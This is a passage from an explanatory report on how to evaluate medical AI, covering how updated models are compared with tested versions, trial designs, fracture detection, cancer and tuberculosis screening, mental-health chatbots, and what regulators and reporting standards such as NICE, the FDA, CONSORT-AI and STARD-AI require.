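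Researchers can keep a result relevant for longer by testing a strategy rather than a particular model, such as having one radiologist read low-risk mammograms and two read high-risk ones. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for teaching software in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*. The model may change quickly, while functions such as adaptive practice and feedback change more slowly, and the teaching aim more slowly still. A better model should usually carry out the strategy at least as well. But a more sensitive model may also flag milder cases, for which the strategy has no proven benefit.

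Developers can also check each new version against the one in the trial, but comparing their label agreement is not enough. If two versions each match 90% of the labels but miss different ones, they disagree with each other in 20% of cases. A new version that corrected the experts' mistakes could even fail such a comparison because it would match fewer labels.

Comparing the two versions' answers directly is more informative. Suppose a trial showed that an AI prevents 10 strokes per 1,000 patients, and a new version gives a different answer for 20 of those 1,000. If a wrong answer raises a patient's risk of a stroke by at most 10 percentage points, the new version can lose at most two of the 10 prevented strokes, even if all 20 new answers are wrong. Developers should always compare a new version with the one in the trial, not with the one just before it, because five updates that each changed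 the answers for another 20 patients could cancel the whole benefit.

This calculation assumes that doctors respond to both versions in the same way. It is also hard to apply to language models, which rarely word their advice identically, so someone has to judge whether two pieces of advice would lead to the same treatment.

If the versions differ too much, researchers can randomise only the patients on whom the versions disagree. The earlier example of a discordant design needed 588 such patients. If the versions disagreed in 2% of cases, both would have to read 29,400 cases to find that many, which is easy for software that reads stored images. The trial would still miss any effect of the update on speed or on users' habits. If the outcome took five years to appear, the developer would probably have replaced both versions by then.

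Finally, researchers can keep a trial running while the AI changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to update models under the rules of a trial and monitor them continuously. Harrison and colleagues instead recommend many short randomised trials that teachers can repeat with each version. In their example, students in English schools spent four weeks revising science either with an AI tutor called Medly or by themselves. The Medly group scored 13.95 out of 35 on a final test, and the other group scored 11.39.

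Trials short enough to keep up with the software can measure only outcomes that appear quickly. A test after four weeks can't show what students will remember in two years. Of the 929 students who began the trial, 31% didn't take the final test, with more missing from the comparison group. Longer trials face the problem METR had with programmers, many of whom no longer wanted to work without AI. They could also miss a harmful update because they average results over several versions.

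### Matching the evidence to the claim

The right evidence depends on what people claim the AI can do:

| What the AI is supposed to do | Evidence needed | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Match experts at finding a condition with a proven treatment | Agreement with good expert labels | Whether staff will act on its answers |
| Find that condition better than experts do | A fair umpire for the disagreements, or outcome-anchored labels | Whether the extra cases are like the old ones |
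| Find a new kind of case | A randomised trial | Whether the trial was large and long enough |
| Give advice whose goal people dispute | Neither labels nor outcomes can settle it | Which outcomes matter most |

Software that helps emergency staff find fractures belongs in the first row. Its users are usually less expert at reading X-rays than the radiologists who write the labels, so the ceiling is not a serious problem. In one study that NICE considered, emergency physicians found 61% of fractures without AI and 74% with it. The committee had doubts about such studies. None took place in British urgent care, and some included the AI's own answer in the reference standard. Experts also thought that staff did better in practice than the studies suggested, which would leave less room for improvement.

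The committee had no data on what happens to people whose fractures staff miss. Its economic model assumed that they suffer only pain until they return, but experts pointed out that a wrist fracture left for two weeks may need a different operation. Researchers could learn more by following patients with missed fractures, without randomising anyone. If a company claimed that its AI found fractures that radiologists miss, researchers would also need a separate test, such as a CT scan, to confirm that the fractures were real.

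Using the Swedish sudden-death model to choose patients for defibrillators requires a trial, because the model flags many people whom doctors would not normally treat. Outcome labels were the right way to build and test the model, but they can't show that the device helps these people. If researchers kept the participants' ECGs, they could later run a newer model on them and check whether the device had helped the people the newer model flagged. But the trial would not have included people whom only the newer model would flag, so it couldn't show whether the device helps them.

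In cancer screening, the right way to test the same software depends on the claim being made for it. A trial like MASAI can show that AI can replace one of two radiologists by checking that interval cancers don't rise much. To show that extra detection saves lives, researchers have to randomise people and compare deaths, because a biopsy can't show whether a cancer would ever have caused harm. A claim that AI prevents needless procedures is easier to test. In the study that Ocker-Serger and colleagues describe, doctors using AI removed 84 of 190 harmless moles instead of 104 and missed no melanomas. A pathologist's label is suitable for testing this claim, though the result is reassuring only if the study included enough melanomas.

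Mental-health advice is the hardest case. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) points out that a factually correct reply can still reassure someone too much or encourage them to distrust doctors. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies disagreed partly because they wanted different things from the chatbot. Measuring outcomes doesn't remove this disagreement. If a chatbot made people less lonely and less likely to see a therapist, researchers could measure both effects, but people would still have to decide which mattered more.

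Almost everyone would want to prevent suicide, but it is rare. If 1 in 10,000 users would otherwise die by suicide during a trial, the trial would need about 470,000 people in each arm to reliably detect a halving of that rate. Expert labels are therefore essential for checking that a chatbot doesn't encourage self-harm, but current tests provide little opportunity to do so. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,707 questions from six public collections used to test health AI. Only 73 mentioned suicidal thoughts, and 62 of those came from forum posts rather than conversations with a chatbot.

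### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

Regulators mostly allow diagnostic AI onto the market without proof that it improves patients' health. In the United States, manufacturers of most AI devices only have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. For software that reads images, they usually do this with evidence of its accuracy. The FDA also lets manufacturers agree with it in advance on which updates they may make and how they will test them. This formalizes how new versions are re-checked, but if the tests use expert labels, they are still limited by the accuracy of those labels.

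The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to show a clinical benefit. This can include outcomes related to diagnosis, so a manufacturer may be able to meet the requirement without showing that patients live longer or feel better. The EU's AI Act will also require makers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

Bodies that advise health services can ask for more evidence. NICE allowed hospitals to use four AI products for detecting fractures for two years, provided the companies gather further evidence, and it may withdraw the guidance if they don't. It wants to know how AI affects treatment decisions and referrals to fracture clinics, and how missed fractures affect patients and hospitals. It restricted a fifth product to research because no study had compared staff with and without it.

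NICE considered early use low-risk because staff still make the decisions and a radiologist or specially trained radiographer later checks the X-ray. Using an AI while gathering evidence about it is sensible when a later check can catch mistakes. It would be a poor approach for an AI that selected people for surgery, because a hospital can't easily reverse an operation if the evidence turns out to be unfavourable.

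The World Health Organization recommends using software to check chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over in certain settings. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* that the recommendation is conditional and rests on evidence of low to moderate certainty. The software can be about as sensitive as human readers, but there is little evidence about its effect on survival or lasting cure. The recommendation is still reasonable, because a laboratory test follows a suspicious X-ray and effective drugs exist. Its main weakness is that some people may never get the test or the drugs. Nguyen and colleagues also want health programmes to recheck the software on local patients after any major update.

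Reporting standards mainly govern what researchers disclose. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the usual checklist for trial reports, including the software version and how people interacted with it. Sounderajah and colleagues report that STARD-AI, the standard for accuracy studies, has 18 new or modified items. Researchers must explain the AI's intended use and how it fits into clinical work, but they can satisfy STARD-AI without following up any patients. For reviewers who compare an AI with clinicians, *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* recommends QUADAS-C, a tool for checking whether the comparison was fair, for example whether both read the same cases.

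Researchers don't always follow these standards. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the 58 trials that named a language model gave enough detail to identify the version. The team seems to have relied on titles and abstracts, so the full reports may identify the version more often. In studies of reasoning models, for example, Gringras and Salahshoor found that researchers reported whether the reasoning feature was on in 21.2% of full articles but only 2.2% of abstracts.

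No comparable standard covers the question sets that developers use to test health chatbots. Rajkomar and colleagues propose that whoever compiles a set describe its questions, as trial reports describe their participants. They found that 5.5% of the questions were about managing a long-term illness, whereas such illnesses account for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. The two figures need not match, because people may ask chatbots about different things than they see doctors about. It would be fairer to compare the test questions with the questions people actually ask chatbots.
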